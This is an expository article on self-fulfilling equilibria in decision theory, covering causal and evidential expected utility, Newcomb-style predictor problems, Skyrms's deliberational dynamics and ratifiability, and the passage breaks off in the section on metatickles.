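# Self-fulfilling equilibria in agents whose beliefs depend on their own choices

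## How a belief about one's own choice can make itself true

In decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what will follow, an agent's belief about its own next act can come true only because the agent holds it. This can happen when the agent treats what it is likely to do as evidence about its situation, then uses that evidence to decide what to do. If the agent expects to take one option, that option looks best and the agent takes it, but the other option would have looked best if the agent had expected to take that one instead. More than one belief can therefore make itself true. Such a belief, together with the choice it leads to, is a self-fulfilling equilibrium. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied these equilibria for decades, and they still disagree about which one an agent should end up in, or will.

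The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from sociology. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a flourishing bank in 1932. A false rumour that the bank is insolvent leads some depositors to withdraw their money, their queue frightens others into doing the same, and within two days the rumour has come true because people acted on it. Merton contrasted this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect the comet's orbit. A footnote describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because it changes people's behaviour.

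Merton required the initial belief to be false, but sometimes there is no settled fact yet for it to contradict. For example, whether a crowd is peaceable may not be settled before the police charge it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore allows the belief to be "false or arbitrary". It is arbitrary if a different belief would have produced a different reality. Biggs also requires that someone involved misunderstand the causal loop and think the belief simply describes how things already stood. Drivers in Britain keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, but they know this, so the custom doesn't count as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

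Like the drivers, the agents that decision theorists study understand the whole loop, but the arbitrariness remains. Explaining the loop might cure a panicking depositor, but these agents already understand it, so their predicament is harder in that respect.

A single person's belief can also make itself true. One of Merton's examples is a student who is sure of failing an examination, worries instead of studying, and fails. In the cases below, the belief affects the choice through the agent's inferences rather than through worry.

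### One agent, forecasting itself

An agent's *choice probability* for an act is the probability the agent assigns, while still deliberating, to doing that act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a feedback loop that these probabilities can start, and credits the idea to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If the agent's acts correlate with some state of the world, usually because somebody has predicted the agent and arranged things accordingly, then its choice probabilities are evidence about that state. The value of each act depends on the probability of the state, and the agent can use those values to work out which act it is likely to choose. This changes its choice probabilities, and the process repeats.

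A *response map* represents this loop as a function that takes the probabilities an agent holds and returns the probabilities that would be accurate if the agent held them. If the map returns a belief unchanged, that belief is a *fixed point*, or self-consistent belief, and holding it makes it accurate.

In the 1950s, economists used a fixed-point argument to address the worry that publishing a forecast would make it false. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave the argument in 1954, and Herbert Simon gave it independently at about the same time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell it in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of machine-learning models that change the data they predict. Let the forecast x be a number between 0 and 1, and let R(x), also between 0 and 1, be the outcome that follows from publishing it. If R has no jumps, at least one forecast comes true when published. This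 is because the graph of R crosses a square from the left edge to the right, starting on or above the diagonal where outcome equals forecast and ending on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. It may meet the diagonal several times, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one meeting point over another.

Fixed points also differ in how nearby beliefs change when the map, or any other rule for adjusting beliefs, is applied repeatedly. A fixed point is *attracting* if nearby beliefs move towards it and *repelling* if they move away. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting beliefs that converge to it. When the rule is a smooth one-variable map, the slope at a fixed point usually determines whether it is attracting or repelling. It is attracting if the slope is between −1 and 1, and repelling if the slope is less than −1 or greater than 1.

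### Two ways to value an act

For the loop to run, the agent needs some way of valuing its acts, and decision theorists have two. Write u(a, s) for the value of doing act a when the world is in state s, where the states are matters the agent cannot affect, such as the contents of a sealed box. *Causal expected utility* averages over the states using their present probabilities:

U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

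*Evidential expected utility* averages over the same states using their probabilities conditional on the act:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Both sums run over all states s. The second formula, unlike the first, lets an act count in its own favour by being evidence of a good outcome. For the first formula, the dependence that matters is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, "causal rather than merely evidential".

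Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree. In Gallow's version, from *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, door 1 hides $1,000,000 or nothing, door 2 hides $10,000 for certain, and the agent may open door 1 alone or both doors. The million is there if a predictor, right 51% of the time, predicted that the agent would open door 1 alone. Evidential expected utility is $510,000 for door 1 alone and $500,000 for both, so an evidential reasoner opens door 1 alone. Now let b be the agent's probability of opening both. Causal expected utility is then 510,000 − 20,000b for door 1 alone and 520,000 − 20,000b for both. Changing b shifts both causal figures equally, so opening both doors stays $10,000 ahead, and a causal reasoner who updates b and recalculates gets the same advice every time.

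### The friendly predictor

In some problems, which option looks better depends on which one the agent expects to take. For example, a reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes and left the other empty. If it predicted that the agent would take box A, it put $100 in A. If it predicted box B, it put $200 in B. The agent knows all this, cares only about the money, and takes one box. Skyrms published a problem like this in 1982, called the Nice Demon.

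Treat the predictor as never wrong, to keep the arithmetic clean, and let p be the agent's choice probability for A. The predictor foresaw A exactly when the agent is going to take A, so the agent's probability that it foresaw A is also p. Box A holds $100 with probability p, and box B holds $200 with probability 1 − p. Causal expected utility follows directly:

U(A) = 100p

U(B) = 200(1 − p)

The two are equal when 100p = 200 − 200p, which gives p = 2/3.

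| Probability of taking A | Causal value of A | Causal value of B | Better box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $200 | B |
| 0.5 | $50 | $100 | B |
| 2/3 | $66.67 | $66.67 | neither |
| 0.8 | $80 | $40 | A |
| 1 | $100 | $0 | A |

There are three self-consistent states. In the first, the agent is certain it will take A, so it thinks A holds $100 and B holds nothing. It therefore takes A, which makes its belief accurate. In the second, the agent is certain it will take B, so it thinks B holds $200 and A holds nothing, and it takes B. In the third, the agent believes it will take A with probability 2/3. It is then indifferent between the options, so their values don't make it take A two times in three. The belief is accurate only if the agent breaks the tie at random in those proportions.

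Suppose the agent gradually raises the probability of whichever box currently looks better, recalculating as it goes (Skyrms's adjustment rules are of this general kind). At p = 0.8, A looks better by $40, so the agent raises p. At p = 0.9, A looks better by $70. The agent ends up certain of A and collects $100. An agent that starts undecided, at p = 0.5, finds B better by $50, so it lowers p until it is certain of B and collects $200. The two agents want the same thing, know the same facts about the predictor and follow the same rule, and differ only in how likely they first thought they were to choose A.

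An agent whose probability of taking A is above 2/3 drifts towards certainty of A, and one whose probability is below 2/3 drifts towards certainty of B. These two ranges are the basins of A and B. The balance at 2/3 is unstable, since any small change in belief starts a drift towards one of the two certainties. A bigger prize in B widens B's basin but never makes it cover the whole range. If B holds $10,000 instead of $200, the balance moves to about 0.99, but an agent that is 99.5% sure of taking A still values A at $99.50 and B at $50, so it still drifts towards A.

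The agent has made no mistake in its calculations. If it is going to take A, then the predictor foresaw this, box B is empty, and an unforeseen last-second switch to B would win nothing. The problem seems to be that the agent got into a situation where this reasoning was correct.

Evidential expected utility evaluates each option on the condition that the agent takes it. A holds $100 given that the agent takes A, and B holds $200 given that it takes B, so V(A) is 100 and V(B) is 200, and neither depends on p. This calculation fails only if the agent is already certain of its choice. If it is certain of A, then "the probability that B is full, given that I take B" conditions on an event with probability zero, and, as Huttegger points out for Newcomb's problem, the standard definition of conditional probability leaves this undefined.

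The same thing can happen with an imperfect predictor and equal prizes. In Gallow's "Cake in Damascus", a fairy godmother has left a cake, worth 10, in whichever of two cities she predicted the agent would visit. Her prediction is right with probability 60% if the agent goes to Aleppo and 90% if it goes to Damascus. If the agent's probability of going to Aleppo is a, causal expected utility is 5a + 1 for Aleppo and 9 − 5a for Damascus, and the two are equal at a = 4/5. Going to Aleppo therefore has the higher causal expected utility for an agent more than 80% confident of going there. Evidential expected utility favours Damascus, at 9 against 6 for Aleppo.

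If the godmother is replaced by Death, who waits in the city where he predicted the agent would go, the example becomes its self-defeating counterpart, "Death in Damascus". The formulas swap, giving 9 − 5a for Aleppo and 5a + 1 for Damascus. Confidence in going to either city now makes the other look better, much like Merton's suicidal prophecy but within one mind. The only self-consistent state is a = 4/5, where the two cities look equally good. Whether the agent settles there depends on how it deliberates. If it adjusts its belief in small steps, it moves towards 4/5 from either side. If it switches completely to whichever city looks better and then reconsiders, it alternates between the two for as long as it deliberates.

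### Which equilibria exist, which one the agent reaches, and which one it ought to be in

These are separate questions, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one of them with the answer to another.

The payoffs, the predictor and the way the agent turns values into choices together determine which equilibria exist. The last of these matters more than one might expect. An agent that always takes the better-looking box has a response map that jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 2/3, so the 1954 argument does not apply to it, and the middle fixed point exists only because the agent breaks ties with a weighted coin. Suppose instead that the agent sometimes slips, and slips more often when the boxes look close in value, so that it takes A with probability 1/(1 + e^(10 − 15p)). The map is now smooth and needs no special assumption about ties to have three fixed points. They lie very near 0, at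 about 0.73 and at about 0.99, and the middle one still repels.

Which equilibrium an agent reaches depends on where it starts and on its rule for changing its mind. The rule determines each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. A basin can be wide or narrow for reasons that have little to do with how good the equilibrium is. For example, an agent that only compared the $100 it would get as an A-taker with the $200 it would get as a B-taker would arrive at B from any starting point short of certainty.

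Philosophers disagree about which equilibrium a rational agent ought to be in. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) holds that B is the rational choice in the Nice Demon problem, even though both acts are *ratifiable*, meaning that each still looks at least as good as the alternative when the agent supposes she has decided on it. If the agent thinks just before deciding that she is likely to choose A, then A has the higher expected utility at that moment. For an idealised agent whose thinking takes no time, Weirich regards that figure as out of date because it leaves out what the decision itself would reveal.

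A defender of the causal calculation can reply that a strong expectation of taking A is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Gallow grants that it may be, but denies that it always is. An agent that follows evidential decision theory goes to Damascus whatever it first expected, so its first expectation is not evidence about the cake. If the agent happened to start out more than 80% confident that it would go to Aleppo, the trip to Damascus would still count as irrational under the causal rule, but would count as rational as soon as the agent decided to go.

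Skyrms would have the agent deliberate until its probabilities settle, evidential decision theorists judge each act by what choosing it reveals, and fixed-point decision theorists have the agent choose the best of its self-consistent beliefs. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi reject the set-up because they doubt that a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its own options. If it shouldn't, there is no p for the loop to start from. Spencer and Wells name both as sceptics in *Why Take Both Boxes?* and disagree with them. In machine learning, when a model's forecasts alter the data, the usual practice is to retrain the model until it stops changing. Researchers there mainly ask when retraining converges and how good the resulting model is.

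## Skyrms: let deliberation run until it settles

In a 1982 article, Brian Skyrms proposed that an agent in the friendly predictor case should follow the feedback loop between its choice probabilities and the value of its options until another calculation would change nothing. He was partly testing a claim that self-aware evidential reasoners would end up agreeing with causal ones, though they need not. *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (Skyrms 1990) develops the idea and includes an appendix on running such deliberations on a personal computer.

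### One round of deliberation

Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, explains that Skyrms represents an undecided agent by its choice probabilities and gives that state of indecision a value of its own. The value is what the agent would expect to get if it picked an act at random in those proportions:

M = Σ p(i) × U(i)

Here p(i) is the choice probability of act i, U(i) is its causal expected utility, and the sum runs over all acts. Skyrms calls M the utility of the status quo, which is the value of the agent's present mix of inclinations.

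Each round begins with some choice probabilities, which the agent uses to work out how probable each state of the world is. It then calculates U for each act, and M, and shifts its choice probabilities towards acts whose U is greater than M. The next round starts from the shifted probabilities. Huttegger calls the continuous version of this process Skyrms's law of motion. In its simplest form, with two acts, the probability of an act changes at a rate proportional to its U minus the other act's U.

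Skyrms restricts the direction of the shift but not its size. A rule "seeks the good" if it raises an act's probability only when that act is worth more than M, and raises the combined probability of all such acts whenever any exist. A *deliberational equilibrium* is a set of choice probabilities that further deliberation leaves unchanged.

All rules that seek the good have the same equilibria. If no act is worth more than M, the rule can't raise any probability, and since the probabilities sum to 1, it can't lower any either. If some act is worth more than M, the probabilities must change. In the running example, the only equilibria are therefore the three self-consistent beliefs, p = 0, 2/3 and 1. The belief p = 0.8 is not an equilibrium, because A is then worth $80 and M is only $72.

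### Two adjustment rules

Skyrms worked mainly with two rules. One adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Let c(i) be the amount by which act i's utility exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The Nash rule is then:

new p(i) = (k × p(i) + c(i)) / (k + Σ c(j))

In *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, Pacuit calls the positive number k the "index of caution". The higher k is, the more slowly the agent changes its mind.

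The other rule comes from evolutionary game theory, where types that do better than average become more common. Skyrms calls it the Darwin rule, and it changes each probability in proportion to the act's success:

new p(i) = p(i) × U(i) / M

This proportional rule needs utilities that are never negative.

Suppose the predictor is friendly, k = 100, and the starting probability of taking box A is 0.8. A is worth $80 and M is $72, so c(A) is 8 and c(B) is 0. The Nash rule raises the probability of A to (80 + 8)/108, or about 0.815, and the proportional rule raises it to 0.8 × 80/72, or about 0.889. If the probability starts at 0.5 instead, B is worth $100 and M is $75, so the Nash rule lowers the probability of A to 50/125, or 0.4, and the proportional rule lowers it to 1/3. The table shows the probability of taking A over four rounds.

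| Round | Nash rule, from 0.8 | Proportional rule, from 0.8 | Nash rule, from 0.5 | Proportional rule, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.889 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.829 | 0.970 | 0.303 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 0.998 | 0.228 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.99999 | 0.175 | 0.00003 |

The rules settle at the same point, but at very different speeds. Starting from 0.8, the proportional rule passes 0.99 in three rounds, while the Nash rule takes more than a hundred.

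Under both rules, an agent that starts close to the balance at 2/3, but not on it, moves away from it. Each round of the proportional rule replaces the odds r = p/(1 − p) with r²/2. Odds of exactly 2 (p = 2/3) stay at 2, but odds of 4 become 8, then 32, then 512, and odds of 1 become 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/128. After eight rounds, an agent that starts at 0.67 has reached 0.989, and one that starts at 0.66 has fallen to about 0.001. Close to the balance, each round of the proportional rule roughly doubles the agent's distance from 2/3. The Nash rule with k = 100 increases a small distance by about a third if the agent is above 2/3 and more than doubles it if the agent is below.

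The proportional rule multiplies the old probability, so an act with probability zero keeps probability zero, however good it looks. Suppose an agent is certain it will pick up $1 when it could pick up $5 instead. The proportional rule leaves it certain forever, while the Nash rule with k = 1 moves it in one round to an 80% chance of taking the $5. Harper reports that Skyrms saw the proportional rule's behaviour here as an advantage, since ordinary Bayesian updating never changes a probability of 0 or 1 either. But the rule doesn't seek the good at such points, so an agent using it should start with a positive probability on everything it could do.

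### A hostile predictor

With the friendly predictor, deliberation almost always ends in certainty. It ends differently in Death in Damascus, a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978 and that Armendt (2019) quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says it is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because its appointment book listed their meeting in Aleppo. Now suppose the man knows that the book is based on reliable predictions of where he will be.

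In the version that Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, analyses, survival is worth 10 and the journey costs 1. Staying pays 0 if Death is in Damascus and 10 if Death is in Aleppo. Fleeing pays 9 if Death is in Damascus and −1 if Death is in Aleppo. Let f be the probability of fleeing, and let the predictions be perfect, so that f is also the probability that Death is in Aleppo:

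U(stay) = 10f

U(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

These are equal when 20f = 9, so f = 0.45. (Khan gives 0.474, which would be right for a perfect predictor if dying in Aleppo scored 0 instead of −1.) If the agent is certain of staying, fleeing looks better by 9, and if the agent is certain of fleeing, staying looks better by 11. The mixture is therefore the only equilibrium.

Whether an agent reaches the equilibrium depends on how much it adjusts in each round. Starting from f = 0.1, an agent using the Nash rule with k = 10 moves to 0.448 in one round and then rises slowly to 0.45. With k = 1, it overshoots to 0.88, falls back to 0.10, and keeps alternating between roughly those two values. Under the proportional rule, with 1 added to every payoff to remove the negative number, it moves to 0.333, then 0.435, then 0.448. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment always converges in Death in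 Damascus, but step-by-step adjustment may oscillate unless the steps shrink over time.

On Skyrms's account, an agent that rests at 0.45 is still undecided. Its only available acts are staying and fleeing, and it values them equally, so if it must act, it breaks the tie somehow. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce give the resting point more authority and treat it as the standpoint from which a rational agent has to choose.

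The calculation also assumes that indecision is worth the average of the acts it might lead to. Schwarz points out in *Decision problems without equilibria* that this can be false. Suppose travel is free, dying is worth −10 and surviving is worth 0. The calculation values an even split between the cities at −5. But if Death can foresee how the man's indecision will resolve, an undecided man is sure to die, so his indecision is worth −10. Going to either city still seems to offer an even chance of survival, worth −5. Both acts now look better than the even split, so the even split is no longer an equilibrium, and the problem has no other.

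Gallow replied that indecision isn't one of the man's options, so its special dangers should not enter the comparison. Schwarz agreed, but answered that those dangers have to count if a theory offers indecision as a solution. The objection is less damaging if the equilibrium is only a belief about what one will do, since an even split is still the one belief that gives the man no reason to lean either way. But then he can use the theory to form expectations about himself, but not to decide where to go. Skyrms had already warned in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that nobody is entitled to assume a solution exists, because a malicious predictor might foresee the outcome of a coin toss too.

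### Several players deliberating together

In a game, the states that matter to each player are the other players' acts. Skyrms assumes that every player's starting probabilities and adjustment rule are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Each player can then do the others' calculations as well as its own, so all of them still know one another's probabilities after every round and can continue deliberating.

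Pacuit works through a married couple's choice of restaurant. Ann prefers Indian food and Bob prefers French. Eating together is worth 2 to the one whose favourite they choose and 1 to the other, and eating apart is worth 0 to both. Each initially leans towards the other's favourite. Ann gives herself a 20% chance of choosing Indian, and Bob gives himself a 10% chance of choosing French. Ann therefore values the Indian restaurant at 1.8 and the French one at 0.1, while Bob values the French one at 1.6 and the Indian one at 0.2. If they acted immediately on these values, each would go to their own favourite and eat alone.

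If they deliberate by the Nash rule with k = 50, Ann's probability for the Indian restaurant rises to 0.221 and Bob's for the French one to 0.122. For a while, each becomes more likely to choose their own favourite. But Ann's probability stays higher than Bob's, and once she is more than two-thirds likely to choose Indian, Bob does better by joining her. They both end up at the Indian restaurant.

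When such a process comes to rest, Ann has no act that would do better than her current mix, given what Bob will do, and the same is true of Bob. Their strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best reply to the other. Skyrms proved that, under these assumptions, the resting points of joint deliberation are exactly the Nash equilibria. For those who doubt that rational players must play an equilibrium, this explains how such players could reach one by maximising expected utility and paying attention to the results.

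The couple's game has three equilibria: the two shared dinners and a mixture in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. If Ann and Bob begin equally inclined towards their own favourites, their deliberation stays symmetric and settles on the mixture. They then meet with probability 4/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get from eating together at either restaurant. The friendly predictor example has the same structure. Skyrms suggests treating it as a coordination game between the agent and the predictor, so that its three self-consistent beliefs are the game's three Nash equilibria.

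### What decides where deliberation ends

The outcome in Skyrms's model depends on where the players start, how they adjust, and which equilibria attract, so the model doesn't pick out one equilibrium in every game. Game theorists had hoped for a procedure that would, and John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built one. Skyrms's model does sometimes rule out an equilibrium that looks unreasonable.

In Harper's example, Row can comply or defy, and Column can attack or back down. If Row complies, Row gets 0.5 and Column gets 1, whatever Column does. If Row defies, both get 0 if Column attacks, while Row gets 1 and Column gets 0.5 if Column backs down. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which Row complies because Column is certain to attack if defied. But the threat is not credible, because attacking would give Column 0 instead of 0.5. Starting from even probabilities, the proportional rule raises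 Column's probability of backing down from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.69, then 0.78, and Row moves to defying.

Harper also claims, too strongly, that the proportional rule defeats the threat from every start at which Column isn't already certain to attack. If Row begins with a 1% chance of defying and Column with a 1% chance of backing down, then after one round Row's chance of defying is about 0.0002, while Column's chance of backing down has hardly changed. Because Row is now so unlikely to defy, Column has almost no reason to change, and they settle on compliance.

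This outcome is fragile, though. Once Row is certain to comply, Column gets 1 whatever it does, so a whole range of probabilities for Column are resting points. If backing down paid Column a penny more in that case, Column's probabilities would start moving again, and Row would eventually defy. A process is *structurally stable* if small changes to its equations leave its overall pattern intact, with the same number of fixed points and the same ones attracting. The friendly predictor example is structurally stable under the Nash rule. Changing the prize in B to $201, or k to 101, still leaves two attracting certainties with one repelling balance point between them, near 2/3.

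Greg Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, apply this idea to individual choice. They argue that a structurally unstable decision problem leaves some qualitative features of rational deliberation undetermined. For this reason, and because deliberation sometimes fails to settle on an act, they reject an argument against causal decision theory by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. More generally, a critic's counterexample needs to survive small changes in how the agent deliberates. Otherwise, the verdict may depend on a detail that the story never specified.

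An equilibrium that survives such changes may still not be sensible, and Harper uses a second game to show that deliberation can settle on the wrong one. The first player can stop the game, which gives both players 1, or continue by choosing Left or Right. The second player learns only that the game has continued, and then replies left or right. The payoffs to the first and second players are 3 and 1 for Left then left, −2 and 0 for Left then right, 2 and 0 for Right then left, and −1 and 1 for Right then right.

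Harper argues that the players should reach Left then left. The best reply to Right leaves the first mover with −1, so a rational first mover who continues must have chosen Left, and the replier can work this out. But if deliberation starts with all acts equally likely, Left and Right are each worth 0.5 to the first mover and stopping is worth 1, so the first mover drifts towards stopping. The probabilities of Left and Right fall at the same rate, so the replier never gets a reason to prefer one reply, and the players end up with 1 each. To avoid this, Skyrms would have to show that rational players wouldn't start from even probabilities. Harper objects that such an argument would be classical game theory, which derives the players' expectations from the game itself instead of taking them as given.

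### The case for deliberating to equilibrium, and the charge of arbitrariness

The best argument for the view starts from a premise most decision theorists accept, that a choice should rest on everything relevant the agent believes when it chooses. The agent's inclination to take box A is relevant because the predictor's forecast tracks it. Skyrms adds a generalised version of a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, on which an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by taking in free information before it chooses. If deliberation is free, the agent should therefore use what it learns by deliberating, and it reaches equilibrium when further deliberation would teach it nothing new. If time runs out first, Skyrms treats the latest expected utilities as the agent's best estimate, so the view still applies.

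A separate argument reaches the same equilibria without an adjustment rule. In Skyrms's "Mean Demon" problem, a reliable demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. It makes the agent lose $50 if it correctly predicted the first act, $100 if it correctly predicted the second, and nothing if it was wrong. Suppose the agent knows that it will maximise expected utility when it acts, and that it will learn nothing further before then. It can't be certain of either act, because the other would then look better. The only belief that fits what it knows about itself gives the first act a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3, so that each has an expected loss of $33.33. If deliberation settles, it would settle there too. The argument is less useful for the friendly predictor, because an agent with the same self-knowledge could be certain of A or certain of B.

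Critics can still object that the adjustment rule is arbitrary. The agent's evidence and desires don't determine whether 0.8 should become 0.815 or 0.889. The index k depends on the agent's temperament. The proportional rule also depends on where zero falls on the utility scale, which decision theorists normally regard as a convention. If every outcome in the friendly predictor example pays $1,000 more, the first step from 0.8 goes to 0.806 instead of 0.889. Skyrms suggests rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1, which makes the answer definite but is also a convention.

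Harper also doubts that the proportional rule describes learning at all. When the probabilities of one's own acts change, the standard way to update is to keep the probability of everything else given each act fixed. In the threat game, treating the changes between two successive rounds this way would require a conditional probability of 1.2, which is impossible. Skyrms replies that quite general ways of learning can be coherent without keeping those conditional probabilities fixed.

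For a single agent choosing between two acts, the arbitrariness is mostly harmless. Every rule that seeks the good has the same equilibria and moves the probabilities in the same direction from any interior starting point, so with the friendly predictor the dividing point is always 2/3. With a third option, the choice of rule can change the outcome. Suppose there is also a box C, which holds $100 if the predictor foresaw C, and the agent starts with probabilities of 0.50 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.26 for C. The boxes are then worth $50, $48 and $26. The proportional rule favours the current leader and takes the agent to A. The Nash rule with k = 100 raises the probabilities of both A and B, and since each extra point of probability adds twice as much value to B, B is worth more than A after one round and the agent ends up with $200. The same thing can happen with two players. If Bob's index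 of caution is 10 and Ann's is still 50, the same initial inclinations as before lead the couple to the French restaurant.

Skyrms's later work offers a partial reply by taking the rule from a theory of learning. In each round, the agent works out which act is currently best, records one observation of that act, and estimates its choice probabilities from the counts so far. In the simplest version, which Skyrms takes from Rudolf Carnap, an act counted n times in N rounds gets probability (n + 1)/(N + m), where m is the number of acts. In the original two-box problem, an undecided agent's probability of taking A goes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on towards zero. This rule has a stronger theoretical basis than the other two, but Harper found that in the stopping game it leads from even probabilities to the same poor outcome. Anyone who calls the agent's final choice rational would also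 have to explain why deliberation should follow this theory of learning and not another. None of these rules helps the agent that starts 80% sure of taking box A.

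## Evidential decision theory: judge each act by what choosing it reveals

An agent that starts out 80% sure of taking box A can avoid the $100 outcome by valuing each box at its evidential expected utility, which is $100 for A and $200 for B whatever the agent's choice probabilities. This removes the feedback loop between those probabilities and the values of the boxes. The response map sends every probability strictly between 0 and 1 to certainty of B, so A has no basin of attraction.

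The best choice still depends on the predictor's reliability. If it is right 90% of the time about either box, A is worth $90 and B is worth $180, so the agent takes B. If it always predicted choices of A correctly but predicted choices of B correctly only 45% of the time, A would be worth $100 and B $90, and the agent would take A. Neither calculation depends on the agent's first inclination.

In evidential decision theory, an act is news, and the agent should do whatever it would be happiest to learn it was going to do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who called this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

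### Newcomb's problem

Lewis's complaint has most force in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the usual version, the certain prize is $1,000 in a transparent box, and the possible $1,000,000 is in an opaque one. The agent takes the opaque box alone or both, and the million is there only if the predictor foresaw the agent taking the opaque box alone. Huttegger supposes that the predictor is right 90% of the time, which gives:

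V(opaque box alone) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box, while a causal reasoner takes both because the second box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque one contains. With these prizes, the evidential reasoner would take both boxes only if the predictor's accuracy were below 50.05%.

People who take one box can reply that they tend to leave with a million dollars, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the evidential reasoner ends up poorer. An artificial agent that trades shares sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks the agent for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is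 a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains this rule in the request. The agent pays because paying would mean that there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing would mean that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying can't prevent a scandal, and the researcher almost always writes to agents that pay and almost never to agents that refuse. On average, an agent that pays loses $100.2 million and an agent that refuses loses $0.6 million.

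Some philosophers accept the evidential advice to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Others, including Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, have tried to show that a careful evidential reasoner would take both boxes.

### Ratifiable acts

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey proposed that an agent should pick an act that it would still favour once it had made its choice. This is the idea of a ratifiable act, which he didn't define formally. Skyrms uses a definition that combines the two kinds of expected utility. Let U(b | a) be the causal expected utility that act b would have if the agent updated its beliefs on the news that it was doing act a:

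U(b | a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(b, s)

Act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as great as U(b | a) for every alternative b. Since U(a | a) equals V(a), the test compares an act's evidential value with what the agent could get by switching after the predictor has made its prediction.

A problem can have one ratifiable act, several, or none. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) gives an example with none. A predictor puts $1,000 in a red box if it predicts that the agent will take the blue box, and in the blue box if it predicts that the agent will take the red one. The table treats both this predictor and the friendly one as infallible.

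| Problem | Act supposed chosen | Its value | Value of switching | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 90% accuracy | Opaque box alone | $900,000 | $901,000 | No |
| Newcomb, 90% accuracy | Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Friendly predictor | A | $100 | $0 | Yes |
| Friendly predictor | B | $200 | $0 | Yes |
| Red and blue boxes | Red | $0 | $1,000 | No |
| Red and blue boxes | Blue | $0 | $1,000 | No |

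Ratifiability gives the causal answer in Newcomb's problem, but it can't choose between A and B. Schwarz describes two rules based on it. The first picks the ratifiable act with the highest causal expected utility at present, so the agent that is 80% sure of A again chooses A. The second picks the ratifiable act with the highest value conditional on being chosen. This rule selects B with the friendly predictor and both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Neither causal nor evidential expected utility gives both of these answers from every starting belief. Schwarz objects that such rules often give no answer in the cases that motivated them, because those cases may have no ratifiable act.

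If the agent can choose between red and blue by tossing a fair coin, then tossing the coin is ratifiable. Halpern proved that some ratifiable act always exists if randomising doesn't itself lower the agent's payoff and gives no evidence beyond what the acts it mixes would give. The proof, like Nash's for games, applies a fixed-point theorem to the function that takes each act to the best replies to it. The second condition fails if the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it foresees a coin toss. Tossing the coin then makes red look better, while choosing red makes blue look better, so again nothing is ratifiable. Harper was content to call cases where either condition fails pathological, but Halpern disagrees about the first condition, since choosing at random takes mental effort for real people.

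Skyrms also proved that an agent can be certain it will do something ratifiable if it knows that it will think, perhaps learn something, and then maximise causal expected utility, and also knows how it will break any tie. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so this agent is certain from the start that it will take both. The evidential value of taking one box is then undefined, and evidential and causal decision theory cannot conflict. With the friendly predictor, the agent can remain unsure between A and B, so both evidential values are well defined and the theories can still conflict. For agents with this much self-knowledge, the friendly predictor is therefore a harder test for evidential decision theory than Newcomb's problem.

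### The tickle defence

The other attempt to get a causal answer from evidential reasoning starts with a thought experiment. Suppose the agent's left little finger tickles exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once the agent has noticed whether its finger tickles, its choice gives it no further evidence about the money, so the tickle *screens off* the contents of the box from the act. The probability of the million is then the same whichever act the agent supposes it will do, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more by either formula.

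Fingers don't tickle so conveniently, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something that does the same job. Something about the agent must allow the predictor to forecast its choice. If the agent is rational, Eells assumed, that something can only affect the choice by affecting the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore already has the evidence that its act would give. Philosophers call a full statement of those beliefs and desires a *metatickle*. If T is the metatickle, then for every state s and act a:

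P(s | a and T) = P(s | T)

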